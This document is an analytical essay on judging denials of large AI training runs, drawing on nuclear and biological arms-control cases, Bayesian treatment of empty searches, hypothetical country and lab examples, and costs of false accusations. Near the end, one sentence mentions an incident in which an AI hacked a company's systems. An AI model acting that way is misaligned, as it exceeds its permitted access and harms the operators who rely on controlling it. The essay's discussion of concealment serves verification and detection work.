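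By then inspectors had returned, with the right to go anywhere. The UN team responsible for chemical and biological weapons and missiles carried out more than 700 inspections at about 400 sites before inspectors withdrew in March 2003. It found some empty chemical warheads and missiles that exceeded the permitted range, but no stocks of chemical or biological weapons. The IAEA found no evidence that Iraq had revived its nuclear program.

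But the inspectors could not confirm Iraq's account of the past. An Iraqi air force document suggested that the country had used 6,500 fewer chemical bombs in its war with Iran than it had declared. Those bombs would have held about 1,000 tonnes of chemical agent. Hans Blix, who led the UN team, told the Security Council in February 2003 that nobody should jump to the conclusion that the agent existed, although he could not rule it out. The US government treated such gaps as support for its claim that Iraq was hiding weapons.

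After the invasion, the Iraq Survey Group, a large American-led team, could search the whole country, read captured documents and question officials in custody. It reported in 2004 that it had found only a small number of old chemical munitions. It judged that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical weapons in 1991. Iraq had done this without UN supervision and could not produce records good enough to prove it.

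A government would have left a gap in the accounts whether it had hidden its bombs or destroyed them without keeping records, so the gap was poor evidence for either. The million or so unaccounted-for AI chips are equally poor evidence of a hidden cluster. Blix answered that the agent might or might not exist, which gave governments little help in deciding what to do but was the right reading of the evidence he had.

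Iraq had also obstructed inspectors for years, and many people took this as a sign of guilt. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests that an agreement could presume a violation when a party refuses to cooperate, as nuclear non-proliferation does. Such a rule gives everyone a reason to let inspectors in, but it doesn't establish what a particular party did. An AI company that refuses to show its records may only be protecting them from competitors.

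### South Africa's complete history

South Africa is the most encouraging case. It joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in July 1991 and gave the IAEA a list of all its nuclear material. The negative claim was that nothing was missing from the list, which was hard to check because South Africa had been enriching uranium since the 1970s.

The inspectors had access to the enrichment plants, their staff and their operating records. They compared the natural uranium that had gone into the plants with the enriched and depleted uranium that had come out. At first the amounts did not seem to match, which could have meant that somebody had kept back material for a bomb. The inspectors then worked through the daily records of the plant that had made the most highly enriched uranium, and judged the declared amounts consistent with what it could have produced. In September 1992 the IAEA reported that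 it had found no evidence that the list was incomplete.

Six months later, President F. W. de Klerk revealed that South Africa had built six nuclear weapons and then dismantled them. The list had been complete, since it included the uranium from the weapons, but the amounts did not show what the material had been for. At the government's request, the IAEA then assessed whether the weapons program had ended, which it later called invaluable experience. Inspectors traced the uranium from the weapons back into storage, interviewed former staff and visited the shafts drilled for a nuclear test. The government had destroyed many of the design documents, but the uranium records survived. The IAEA found no indication that sensitive parts of the program remained, and nothing since has contradicted that finding. South Africa is now among the states for which the agency draws the broader conclusion.

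To verify past activity, inspectors need roughly three things, which are a government that wants them to succeed, production records from the whole period, and material they can still measure. An AI company could supply the equivalent of the first two by opening logs of everything its chips had done. In South Africa's case, the public had none of the three and had to rely on the IAEA's report.

### The Soviet biological program

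The Soviet Union ratified the Biological Weapons Convention in 1975 and maintained that it complied. The convention has no inspection system, so other countries had no right to check.

In April 1979 anthrax killed at least 66 people in Sverdlovsk. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The US government suspected an accident at a military laboratory, but some outside scientists, including the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson, found the Soviet explanation plausible after hearing from doctors who had treated the victims.

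The Soviet Union was in fact running the largest biological weapons program in history. Biopreparat ran much of it under the cover of developing vaccines and medicines, and did some of that work too. The West learned how large the program was after Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of one of Biopreparat's institutes, defected to Britain in 1989. When American and British experts visited four of the sites in January 1991, their hosts still denied that the work was for weapons. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the program in 1992. Meselson's team then went to Sverdlovsk and mapped where the victims had been on a single day. Most had been in a narrow strip downwind of the military laboratory.

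Access to the victims' families and the local geography made it possible to establish the cause of one accident years later, but it could not have shown the size of the program. The institutes looked like the civilian laboratories they claimed to be, from the outside and partly from the inside. A data center poses the same problem because it usually does real civilian work.

The case also weakens the argument that a large secret program can't have existed because nobody leaked it. If each of 10,000 people had independently had a 0.2% chance of exposing the program in a given year, the chance of a year without a leak would have been about two in a billion. Yet no senior scientist from the program reached the West for about 15 years. Many employees knew only their own part of the work, and talking was extremely dangerous. The absence of leaks from a large staff is much better evidence that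 nothing happened in a country where people can resign and talk to reporters.

### A search with a stated threshold

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO) monitors for nuclear explosions worldwide. Its sensors pick up vibrations in the ground, sound in the oceans and the air, and radioactive particles and gases. It has certified 307 of its 337 planned facilities. In a statement on 6 February, the CTBTO (2026) said it can detect explosions equivalent to about 500 tonnes of TNT or more, roughly 3% of the yield of the Hiroshima bomb.

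The evidence for this figure is good because North Korea announced its tests and the network had detected all six. More than 100 facilities recorded the last one, in September 2017. The CTBTO's *The longest nuclear test-free period since 1945* (2026) says that more than eight years have passed since the last "declared or detected" test. That wording does not rule out a small test that nobody declared or detected.

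The threshold is approximate. The organization's head, Robert Floyd, said in April 2026 that it was "way less confident" below 500 tonnes, according to Rudaw. Sensitivity also depends on location. *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* (Liang, 2026) cites a 2020 report which found that near known test sites, comparison with earlier recordings may reveal explosions of a few tonnes or less. An explosion in a large underground cavity produces much weaker vibrations. In rock, the reduction is equivalent to dividing the yield by 20 to 40, so a 300-tonne explosion would look like one of 8 to 15 tonnes.

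On 6 February 2026, a senior US official, Thomas DiNanno, accused China of carrying out a nuclear test on 22 June 2020 and of trying to muffle its tests in this way. Other US officials have placed the test at Lop Nur, China's test site. DiNanno also said that China had prepared for tests with yields of hundreds of tons. China denied the accusation. In a statement on 6 February, the CTBTO said that its network had detected no event with the characteristics of a nuclear test at the time of the alleged test.

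Eleven days later the CTBTO (2026) added that its sensors had recorded two very small seismic events, 12 seconds apart, at 9:18 that morning, Greenwich time. The published coordinates place them nearly 60 kilometers from each other. Both were far below the 500-tonne level, and the organization said it could not confidently assess their cause from this data alone. The two statements are compatible because sensors can record an event that is too small to identify.

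China used only the first. Its ambassador in Vienna, Li Song, cited the lack of a detection as a firm rebuttal of the charge (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026) and said that it "fully demonstrates" China's case (China Daily, 2026). The network's result does not fully demonstrate that case. It is strong evidence against an unmuffled test of more than 500 tonnes, but the United States had alleged something that the network might well miss. The seismology preprint *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020* lists three remaining possibilities: an event too small for the network, an event that the analysts missed, or no event.

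Other investigations were also inconclusive. The Norwegian seismology foundation NORSAR found a small signal with features that can indicate an explosion, but a natural earthquake recorded by only one good station can show the same features, so NORSAR could neither confirm nor refute the allegation. Rodgers and Bermudez, in *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China's Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur*, compared commercial images of one tunnel area from 26 March and 25 June 2020 and saw no significant change. They noted that a test could have taken place in another part of the site, or in that tunnel without any visible sign.

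Analysts had earlier reported new drilling and construction at Lop Nur, so they knew China was maintaining the capacity to test. They could not tell from this whether anyone had used that capacity on a particular day, and the same problem arises with a data center.

Seismologists can use experiments to lower their detection threshold. On 30 September 2026 the United States set off conventional explosives underground to get better at detecting small nuclear blasts, according to The Straits Times' *US says it conducted experiment* (2026). An AI developer could do the equivalent by carrying out a training run of known size at an unannounced time and place while outsiders try to find it. A series of such trials would measure the probability of detection.

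### What open-source analysts found and missed

Open-source analysts have had some successes in the nuclear field. In June 2021, Decker Eveleth and Jeffrey Lewis of the Middlebury Institute in California announced that China was building about 120 missile silos in the desert near Yumen. Within two months, other analysts had found two more fields, bringing the total to around 300.

These searches worked partly because the analysts knew what to look for. China had built similar silos at a training area and covered the construction with large domes. Eveleth searched satellite images of other deserts for the same domes, and they stood out because the silos lay a few kilometers apart in a regular grid.

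Syria's reactor had no such pattern. Syria had not declared it, and without an additional protocol the IAEA could not give assurance that the country had no undeclared facilities. The building stood by the Euphrates in the province of Dair Alzour and looked like a plain square from above. Commercial images of it existed from 2003, but no outside analyst is known to have identified it before Israel bombed it in September 2007. Analysts at the Institute for Science and International Security, a Washington think tank, found the site in archived images the following month, after press reports gave its rough location. The most revealing evidence was photographs taken inside the building, which the US government released in 2008.

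Syria cleared the site and said the building had nothing to do with nuclear work. In 2011 the IAEA concluded the building was "very likely" a reactor that Syria should have declared, and in 2023 the agency had no new information that would change this assessment.

Three silo fields found and one reactor missed don't imply a 75% success rate, because analysts publish what they find, while outsiders learn of a miss only if a government or an insider reveals it. The silos were also much easier to find than the reactor. A data center with indoor cooling equipment is more like the Syrian reactor, since it is easy to overlook until somebody points to it, even though it is then easy to confirm.

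### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

Nuclear inspectors can learn a lot from finding equipment that has few ordinary uses. For example, making transformers did not require a hundred truckloads of electromagnetic enrichment equipment. But the additional protocol's equipment lists leave out items with both nuclear and ordinary uses, as Rosenthal and colleagues note. Nearly all AI hardware would have a similar mix of uses, so finding a hundred thousand chips would reveal very little about whether a frontier training run took place.

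Training runs are also short. Iraq worked for years to produce enriched uranium, so inspectors who came twice a year would have had many chances to find the program if they had been allowed into the right buildings. A run of 10^27 FLOP on all of Colossus 2 would take about 13 days. If inspectors came every six months, the chance of a visit during the run would be 7%. For a 100-day run on a smaller cluster, it would be 55%.

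A third difference is that nuclear work can leave physical traces that last for years. In 2019 and 2020, inspectors found man-made uranium particles at three places in Iran that it had not declared (IAEA 2025). The IAEA concluded that these sites belonged to a secret program that had lasted until the early 2000s. The particles were still there more than 15 years later, even though Iran had tried to clean the sites. A finished training run leaves no comparable residue on the chips. Its main product is a file, and the weights of a model with a trillion parameters fit on a single drive. If the owner deletes the logs, an inspector who arrives a month later may find only servers doing ordinary work.

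Nobody could audit a computing history the way the IAEA audited South Africa's uranium, because computing leaves no material to weigh. Uranium that goes into a plant either stays there or comes out, and inspectors can weigh it years later. Records can show how somebody used an hour of computing, but if nobody kept any at the time, no later measurement can replace them.

Outsiders have one advantage over the nuclear inspectors, because no country can make frontier chips as a byproduct of another industry, and the few companies that make them know how many they have shipped. Iraq obtained some of its secret uranium as a byproduct of making fertilizer, so watching the international uranium trade would not have revealed all of it.

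Baker is cautiously optimistic about verifying AI treaties, and argues that with the right preparations, the foreseeable difficulties would be no worse than those states overcame in nuclear arms control. Those preparations include secure ways to check what chips have done and an initial, incomplete inspection system that states can strengthen later. This optimism applies to inspectors with access, not to outsiders with satellite images. It also depends on starting early, since all the strongest nuclear verification systems grew out of weaker ones, and nonproliferation inspections at first covered only research reactors.

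## Weighing the evidence and wording the finding

Blix's inspectors could describe exactly what they had and had not found in Iraq, but governments still drew opposite conclusions from those findings. An analyst who searches for a training run and finds nothing can make such disputes easier to settle by stating how likely the run seemed before the search and how likely the search was to detect it if it had taken place. Readers can then use those two numbers to calculate how likely it is that the run took place.

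### What an empty search is worth

If a run seems 10% likely before anyone searches, then 100 of 1,000 such situations should involve a run. A search with a detection probability of 80% would find 80 of these runs and miss 20. If it raises no false alarms, it would also find nothing in the 900 situations without a run. A run took place in 20 of the 920 situations where the search finds nothing, so finding nothing lowers the probability of a run from 10% to 2.2%.

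The general rule is:

new probability = p(1 − d) / (p(1 − d) + 1 − p)

Here p is the prior, meaning the probability of a run before the search, and d is the detection probability.

| Prior | After a search with d = 30% | With d = 80% | With d = 95% | d needed to reach 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.7% | 0.2% | 0.05% | None |
| 10% | 7.2% | 2.2% | 0.6% | 91% |
| 50% | 41% | 17% | 4.8% | 99% |

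If an analyst initially puts the probability that a run took place at 10%, a search that finds nothing lowers it to 1% only if the search would catch about 91% of such runs. Neither the coverage of public databases nor Clymer's satellite test establishes a detection rate that high for sites nobody has located.

False alarms change the result only slightly. If the search raised a false alarm in 10% of the situations without a run, the 2.2% would become 2.4%. How analysts handle alarms matters more, because an alarm they wrongly dismiss counts as a missed run, so d must be lower.

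Philosophers of science have used the same reasoning to test the slogan "absence of evidence isn't evidence of absence". On one common view, an observation favors whichever hypothesis makes it more probable. An empty search is certain if there was no run (again ignoring false alarms) and has probability 1 − d if there was one, so it favors "no run" unless d is zero, though perhaps very weakly. A standard example is the failure to find a fossil intermediate between two species. Few animals fossilize and people dig up few of the fossils, so the gap is only weak evidence against a common ancestor. A defender of the slogan can answer that scientists speak of objective evidence only when they know the relevant probabilities, and that without them an empty search only gives someone a reason for doubt. That objection has some force here, since most detection probabilities for training runs are educated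 guesses.

The prior is also a judgment. It should reflect what the developer would gain from the run, what it has done before and whether it had the means. Careful people can disagree about it, so an analyst should publish d separately. Readers can then multiply their own prior odds that the run took place by 1 − d. With d at 80%, odds of 1 to 9 become 1 to 45, and even odds become 1 to 5.

### Why the sources cannot simply be multiplied

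Suppose an analyst checks satellite images, electricity records and job postings, and each source would reveal 60% of runs. If their misses are independent, all three would miss 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4, or 6.4%, of runs. Finding nothing in any of them would then lower the probability that a run took place from a prior of 10% to 0.7%.

But a developer who hides the building will probably also hide the electricity use and recruit quietly. Suppose there is an even chance that the developer tried to conceal the run, and that concealment cuts each source's chance of detecting it from 60% to 10%. All three sources would then miss 6.4% of open runs and 73% of concealed ones, or about 40% overall. The final probability that a run took place is 4.2%, six times the earlier figure.

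The analyst has to calculate the share of runs missed with and without concealment, and only then average the two. Averaging each source's detection rates first still gives too optimistic a result. The average of 60% and 10% is 35%, and three independent sources that each detect 35% of runs would together miss only 27%.

If a run took place despite these three empty searches, it was almost certainly concealed. A fourth source that is also weak at detecting concealed runs would therefore lower the final probability of a run only from 4.2% to 3.6%. A source that caught 60% of runs, whether or not they were concealed, would lower it to 1.7%. Counting chips at the factory comes closest to this, because a roof over the cooling units does not hide the sale of the chips.

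Sources can also miss the same things when nobody is hiding anything. The physicist Arthur Eddington imagined a scientist who fishes with a two-inch mesh and concludes that no sea creature is shorter than two inches. Casting the same net again would not correct the mistake. Visible-light and thermal images may both miss small sites, and papers that rely on Clymer's test share its errors. Koopmanschap and Barten rightly say that combining methods raises the detection probability further when the methods are independent of each other.

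Inspectors can create independence by choosing sites at random, though the public can't order such inspections. Parshall considers a run of 10^26 FLOP spread over two years and about 130 clusters of 16 H100s, each behind the electricity meter of a much larger consumer. The United States has roughly 235,000 sites that could hide such a cluster. If inspectors always recognize a cluster when they visit, fewer than 3,000 random inspections a year would give them a 95% chance of finding at least one. For comparison, the American workplace safety agency carries out about 30,000 inspections a year. A run of 10^25 FLOP would need only 13 clusters, so the same chance of finding one would require about 24,000 inspections a year.

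### A country with few chips

How far public evidence can lower the probability that a run took place depends heavily on the claim. The probabilities in the worked cases here are assumptions, because nobody has measured them, and readers who disagree can substitute their own.

In a hypothetical case, a country denies that anyone carried out a 10^27 FLOP training run on its territory in the 100 days from 1 March to 8 June 2026. Sales estimates, customs records and company accounts suggest that the country has 20,000 H100e. The analyst sees a 5% chance that the true number is above 40,000.

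At a cautious 60% utilization, the run needs 97,500 H100e, almost five times the estimate. If errors in the estimate follow a lognormal distribution, the chance of an error that large is less than 0.01%. That figure is unreliable because the distribution describes ordinary errors, not problems such as an overlooked smuggling route. A chance between 0.1% and 2% is easier to defend. If a country with enough chips would have a 5% to 30% chance of using them this way, the probability of the run is between 0.005% and 0.6% before anyone looks at satellite images.

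The same country looks very different over a longer period:

| Period | H100e needed at 60% utilization | Compared with the estimate | Chance that the country has enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 days | 97,500 | 4.9 times | 0.1% to 2%, by judgment |
| One year | 26,700 | 1.3 times | About 25% |
| Two years | 13,400 | 0.7 times | About 83% |

Parshall calculates that about 20,000 H100s could finish such a run in 740 days, even at 40% utilization. They would use about 32 megawatts including cooling, and only around fifty industrial sites in the United States use enough power to hide that much. So for the longer periods, the analyst would have to go back to looking for buildings.

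The finding in this case depends most on the upper limit on the chips the country could use. If the denial also covers runs by the country's companies abroad, that limit depends on the records of foreign cloud companies, which the public rarely sees. The country's companies would have to rent at least another 77,500 H100e for the 100 days, which would cost about $370 million at $2 per H100e-hour.

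### A large state and a secret site

Suppose a large state denies having an undeclared data center with 100,000 H100e. Such a site would be somewhat larger than Huawei's campus at Horinger, which has about 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Outsiders found Horinger, but nobody is known to have tried to hide it.

Koopmanschap and Barten think that a site of this size would be hard to conceal, though not impossible. The analyst might turn that judgment into a 90% detection probability for an open site and 30% for a concealed one. A secret site is likely to be concealed, so the analyst might assume a 70% chance of serious concealment. The overall detection probability is 48%, and if the search finds nothing, a prior of 10% falls to 5.5%.

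The next table changes one assumption at a time and leaves the others at their central values.

| Assumption | Central value | Range | Final probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior | 10% | 3% to 25% | 1.6% to 15% |
| Chance of concealment, if the site exists | 70% | 50% to 90% | 4.3% to 6.6% |
| Detection probability for a concealed site | 30% | 50% to 10% | 4.1% to 6.8% |
| Detection probability for an open site | 90% | 95% to 80% | 5.3% to 5.8% |

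With every assumption at its most favorable value, the final probability is 0.8%. With every assumption at its least favorable, it is 22%.

The prior affects the result most, but it is also the number with the least public evidence behind it. The search is too weak to bring people with different priors to similar conclusions. Only much better detection of concealed sites would do that. If the search had a 90% chance of detecting a run at either a concealed or an open site, the final probability of a run would be 1.1% from a prior of 10% and 3.2% from a prior of 25%.

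Chip records could lower the prior, since the site has to get its chips from somewhere, but at present they don't lower it much. The site would need about a tenth of the million or so chips that Koopmanschap and Barten expect to remain unaccounted for. Broadcom shipped enough chips for Google to fill such a site in about five days of the third quarter of 2026. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* still recommends that governments put more effort into tracking chips than into hunting for secret data centers, partly because separate data centers can increasingly work as one. Finding one building may therefore reveal only part of a run.

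### A leading lab and its own data centers

A leading lab's denial of a 10^26 FLOP run is much harder to test. Suppose the lab has 1.7 million H100e in known data centers, about what OpenAI used at the end of 2025, and the denial covers 1 March to 30 June. At 40% utilization, the run would take 1.46 million H100e-days, or 0.7% of what the lab's chips could provide in those four months. The lab wouldn't need to hide a building or buy a chip, and the run would hardly affect its accounts.

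A prior near 50% that the run took place seems reasonable, with a range of 20% to 80%. Leading labs train large models constantly, but IT之家 reported that Anthropic's Sam McCandlish put most of the Claude models released in 2026 below 10^26 FLOP. If the run took place, public evidence might have a 5% chance of revealing it, with a range of 1% to 20%. An empty search lowers the probability from 50% to 49%. Across both ranges, the resulting probability is between 17% and 80%.

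Anthropic's own charts are a reason to keep the detection probability low. They show three internal models, from August, September and November 2026, none of which had been available to the public, as 机器之心 reported on 5 December. The November model was clearly more capable than Fable 5.2, Anthropic's best released model. The charts don't show how much computation was used to train each model, so they don't prove that any of the runs exceeded 10^26 FLOP, but they do show that released models alone were a poor guide to what the company had trained.

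The lab's denial may be better evidence than the whole public search. Suppose a lab that had carried out the run would deny it 10% of the time, because lying is risky, and a lab that had not would deny it 90% of the time. A denial would then lower the probability that the run took place from 50% to 10%. If lying carried no risk, a lab would deny the run whether or not it had carried it out, so a denial would not change the probability.

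Dean and Larsen want false reports on computing to be punishable. As a first step, they would have each company include its report in the safety framework that California's SB 53 requires. The company would state explicitly that it was not doing capabilities work on outside computers or under another label. They expect chief executives and boards would then check their own companies more carefully. They list remaining risks, including executives who lie, work that gets around the measure without anyone lying, and conspiracies that the leadership doesn't know about.

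An auditor with the job logs could lower the probability of a hidden run much further. If the audit would catch 90% of hidden runs, finding none would reduce the 10% that remains after the denial to 1.1%. But a company that lies in public might also falsify its logs. If the audit would catch only half of the runs at such a company, the probability would fall only to 5.3%. The result depends most on how likely the inside evidence is to reveal a run that the company wants to hide. A power meter like the one that Kimpson and colleagues simulated might add little, since a run of 10^26 FLOP could be one small job among many.

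### The argument that finding nothing shows good concealment

When a search finds nothing, some people say that a secret program would naturally leave no trace. Webster comes close to this argument in *Beijing Military City may be top cover for a covert AGI program*. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can.

Beijing Military City is a nickname for a huge construction site southwest of the Chinese capital, where work began in mid-2024. According to Asia Times, the Financial Times reported that satellite images showed at least 100 cranes there, and that military experts expected fortified bunkers for China's leaders. Webster, a senior fellow at the Atlantic Council think tank in Washington, suggests that the site could also hold a giant data center. The site has space, heavy security and signs of underground building,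 and a nearby lake could provide cooling and partly mask the heat. Webster acknowledges that a preliminary, non-specialist review found no public evidence of large-scale AI computing there, but adds that China's leaders would try to conceal such a program.

This is a reasonable explanation of why the search might have failed, and Webster says only that the site "may" have this purpose. But it is not evidence for the data center. If concealment reduces d to zero, finding nothing leaves the prior unchanged. An empty search can never raise the probability of a data center, because a site without one is at least as likely to show no sign of one.

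Signs of secrecy would be evidence of a data center if a data center explained them better than the alternative, a wartime command center. Flerov could learn something from the silence of American physicists because physicists normally publish. But a command center would also have guards, underground construction and blocked roads. Asia Times mentions that guards or other obstacles kept reporters from the site, which is about equally likely under both explanations.

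Adding concealment to the theory also makes it less probable. If the prior probability of a data center at the site is 2%, and only one in four such centers would have escaped every search so far, the probability that one is there and has escaped is 0.5%. After the searches find nothing, the probability that a data center is there is also about 0.5%. Anyone who wants to keep it at 2% has to argue that the searches had no chance of finding one.

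Outsiders could test the theory's predictions. A site with 100,000 H100e needs 85 to 210 megawatts of IT power, so it needs large power lines and substations or its own power plant. The waste heat would also warm the lake. Lakes lose very roughly 20 to 50 watts per square meter for each degree that their surface is warmer than usual. At that rate, 100 megawatts of waste heat would keep a square kilometer of water 2 to 5 degrees warmer, and a gigawatt would warm it too much to overlook. In a cold Beijing winter, an analyst could compare the ice on this lake with the ice on nearby lakes.

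If a lake-cooled data center would leave an unusual gap in the ice 80% of the time, and other lakes nearby almost always freeze over, normal ice would cut the odds that such a center exists to about a fifth of their previous value. Normal ice would not count against a center that is cooled another way or has not started operating. Power lines too small for the load would also count against the theory, as would records that place nearly all of China's advanced chips somewhere else. Whoever proposes the theory should say before the search which of these results would change their mind, and by how much.

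Webster's case for a single campus is also open to question. Webster argues that separate sites lose efficiency because data takes time to travel between them. They do, but a developer could make up for the loss with about a fifth more chips at the 83% efficiency achieved in one public experiment. Parshall finds in simulations that splitting a run between sites makes little difference to the computation it needs, unless the run uses many sites with little memory and slow connections. A state that wanted secrecy might prefer several ordinary buildings to one of the most closely watched construction sites in China.

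### Wording the finding

A finding should be as strong as the evidence allows. The words below form one possible scale, with limits chosen by judgment.

| Wording | Evidence required | Limits to state | When to review it |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Could not have" | A high estimate of usable chips that is still well below what the run needed at 60% utilization | Whether the count includes smuggled and rented chips | Before applying it to a later period |
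| "Very unlikely" | A final probability below 1% even with pessimistic assumptions, and at least one strong source that concealment barely affects | Smallest run and site that the search could find | After six months, or when new accounts or models appear |
| "Probably did not" | A final probability below 10% even with pessimistic assumptions | The prior, and the detection probability with and without concealment | After three months |
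| "No indication found" | A documented search, but too little detection to support a conclusion | Places, dates and sources the analyst searched and those left out | At the next search |
| "Cannot be assessed" | An argument that the available sources would almost certainly miss the run | The access that would allow an assessment | When access changes |

For the country with few chips, chip counts support "could not have" for the 100 days, as long as the claim concerns its own territory. For the one-year claim, they support at most "no indication found". The finding for the large state is also "no indication found", because its pessimistic estimate of 22% is too high to justify "probably did not", even though its central estimate is 5.5%. The leading lab's denial cannot be assessed from public evidence.

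"No indication found" is the easiest wording to misuse, because readers tend to read it as "did not happen". The IAEA avoids this by drawing the stronger conclusion only where it has enough access. An analyst without such access can state the search's limits alongside the result. For the large state, the finding might read: "We found no indication of an undeclared data center with 100,000 H100e in the country between March and June 2026. Our search would have found an open site about 90% of the time and a concealed one about 30% of the time. We did not have usable images of two provinces, and we did not look for smaller sites. We will review this finding by 30 September 2026."

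Whoever writes the finding should also state what it would not rule out, even if correct. IT之家 reports that, according to McCandlish, relying only on a threshold of 10^26 FLOP had left the Hugging Face incident outside regulation. A correct finding that nobody had exceeded the threshold would therefore not have ruled out that incident, in which an AI hacked the company's systems.

A finding about March to June needs a review date because new evidence about those months keeps arriving, including company accounts, released models and archived images. People also tend to apply an old finding to the present, when the developer may have more chips. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that the record for computing capacity in a single data center has doubled every seven months since August 2024. If the small country's stock grew that fast, it would have enough chips for the 100-day run in about 16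 months. If the claim is about a capability instead of a fixed number of FLOP, better algorithms would also reduce the number of chips needed. With the same growth in chips and the sixfold yearly gain that Ho and colleagues estimate, the country would have enough in only about six months.

A finding can also come too late to be useful. Parshall uses a formula for the longest training run worth starting:

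T = 1 / (g_H + g_S + g_I)

The three rates are the natural logarithms of the yearly growth factors for hardware performance per dollar, algorithmic efficiency and spending. A developer planning a run longer than T would do better to wait for improved chips and methods. At today's growth factors of 1.37, 3 and 3.5 a year, T is about 4.5 months. Under a treaty that slowed growth to 6%, 50% and 3% a year, it would be about two years. Parshall uses the same rates to judge how quickly a secret run loses its value, and so how soon inspectors need to find it. By that standard, Anthropic's accounts for January 2026, published almost ten months later, would have come much too late.

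### What each kind of error costs

A false negative lets a developer keep a forbidden model and may wrongly persuade others that they are safe. A false accusation can damage a company that kept its word, or push it to reveal trade secrets to clear its name. Between states, a false accusation can lead one side to abandon an agreement that the other was observing, or to speed up its own program to match one that doesn't exist.

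Suppose A is the harm from accusing an innocent developer and M is the harm from staying silent about a real violation. If the probability of a violation is q, accusing has an expected harm of (1 − q) × A and staying silent has an expected harm of q × M. An accusation is therefore worth making only if q is greater than A / (A + M). This threshold is 50% if the two harms are equal, and 10% if staying silent about a violation is nine times as bad as a false accusation.

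At 5.5%, the large state falls below both limits. But a government can also ask for an inspection, which does much less harm than an accusation. If an unnecessary inspection does a fiftieth as much harm as a missed violation, it is worth requesting whenever q is above 2%. Evidence that is too weak for an accusation can therefore still justify an inspection. The analyst's job is to report q honestly, without raising it because a missed run would be terrible or lowering it because an accusation would be. An analyst who does either makes the decision for the reader without telling them.

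False accusations become more likely when analysts watch many developers. Suppose one developer in 50 breaks the rules, and a search flags 80% of violators and 5% of those who comply. About three-quarters of the developers it flags will be innocent, so a flag justifies a closer look but not, on its own, a public accusation.

The chance of detection also affects whether anyone tries to cheat. Parshall cites a rule from the theory of inspections, in which a rational actor cheats only if:

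probability of being caught < gain / (gain + penalty)

If a state's gain from cheating equals the penalty, a 50% chance of getting caught is enough to deter it. If the state thinks a frontier model is worth 19 times the penalty, inspectors need a 95% chance of catching it. With random inspections, meeting a higher standard does not take many more visits. Parshall estimates that going from 90% to 95% takes about 1.25 times as many, and from 95% to 99% about 1.4 times as many.

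That rule assumes that compliant developers are never punished. If they face a chance f of punishment, cheating raises the chance of punishment by only d − f, and the threat deters cheating only when (d − f) × penalty is greater than (1 − d) × gain. When the gain equals the penalty, a 20% chance of false punishment raises the detection probability needed for deterrence from 50% to 60%.
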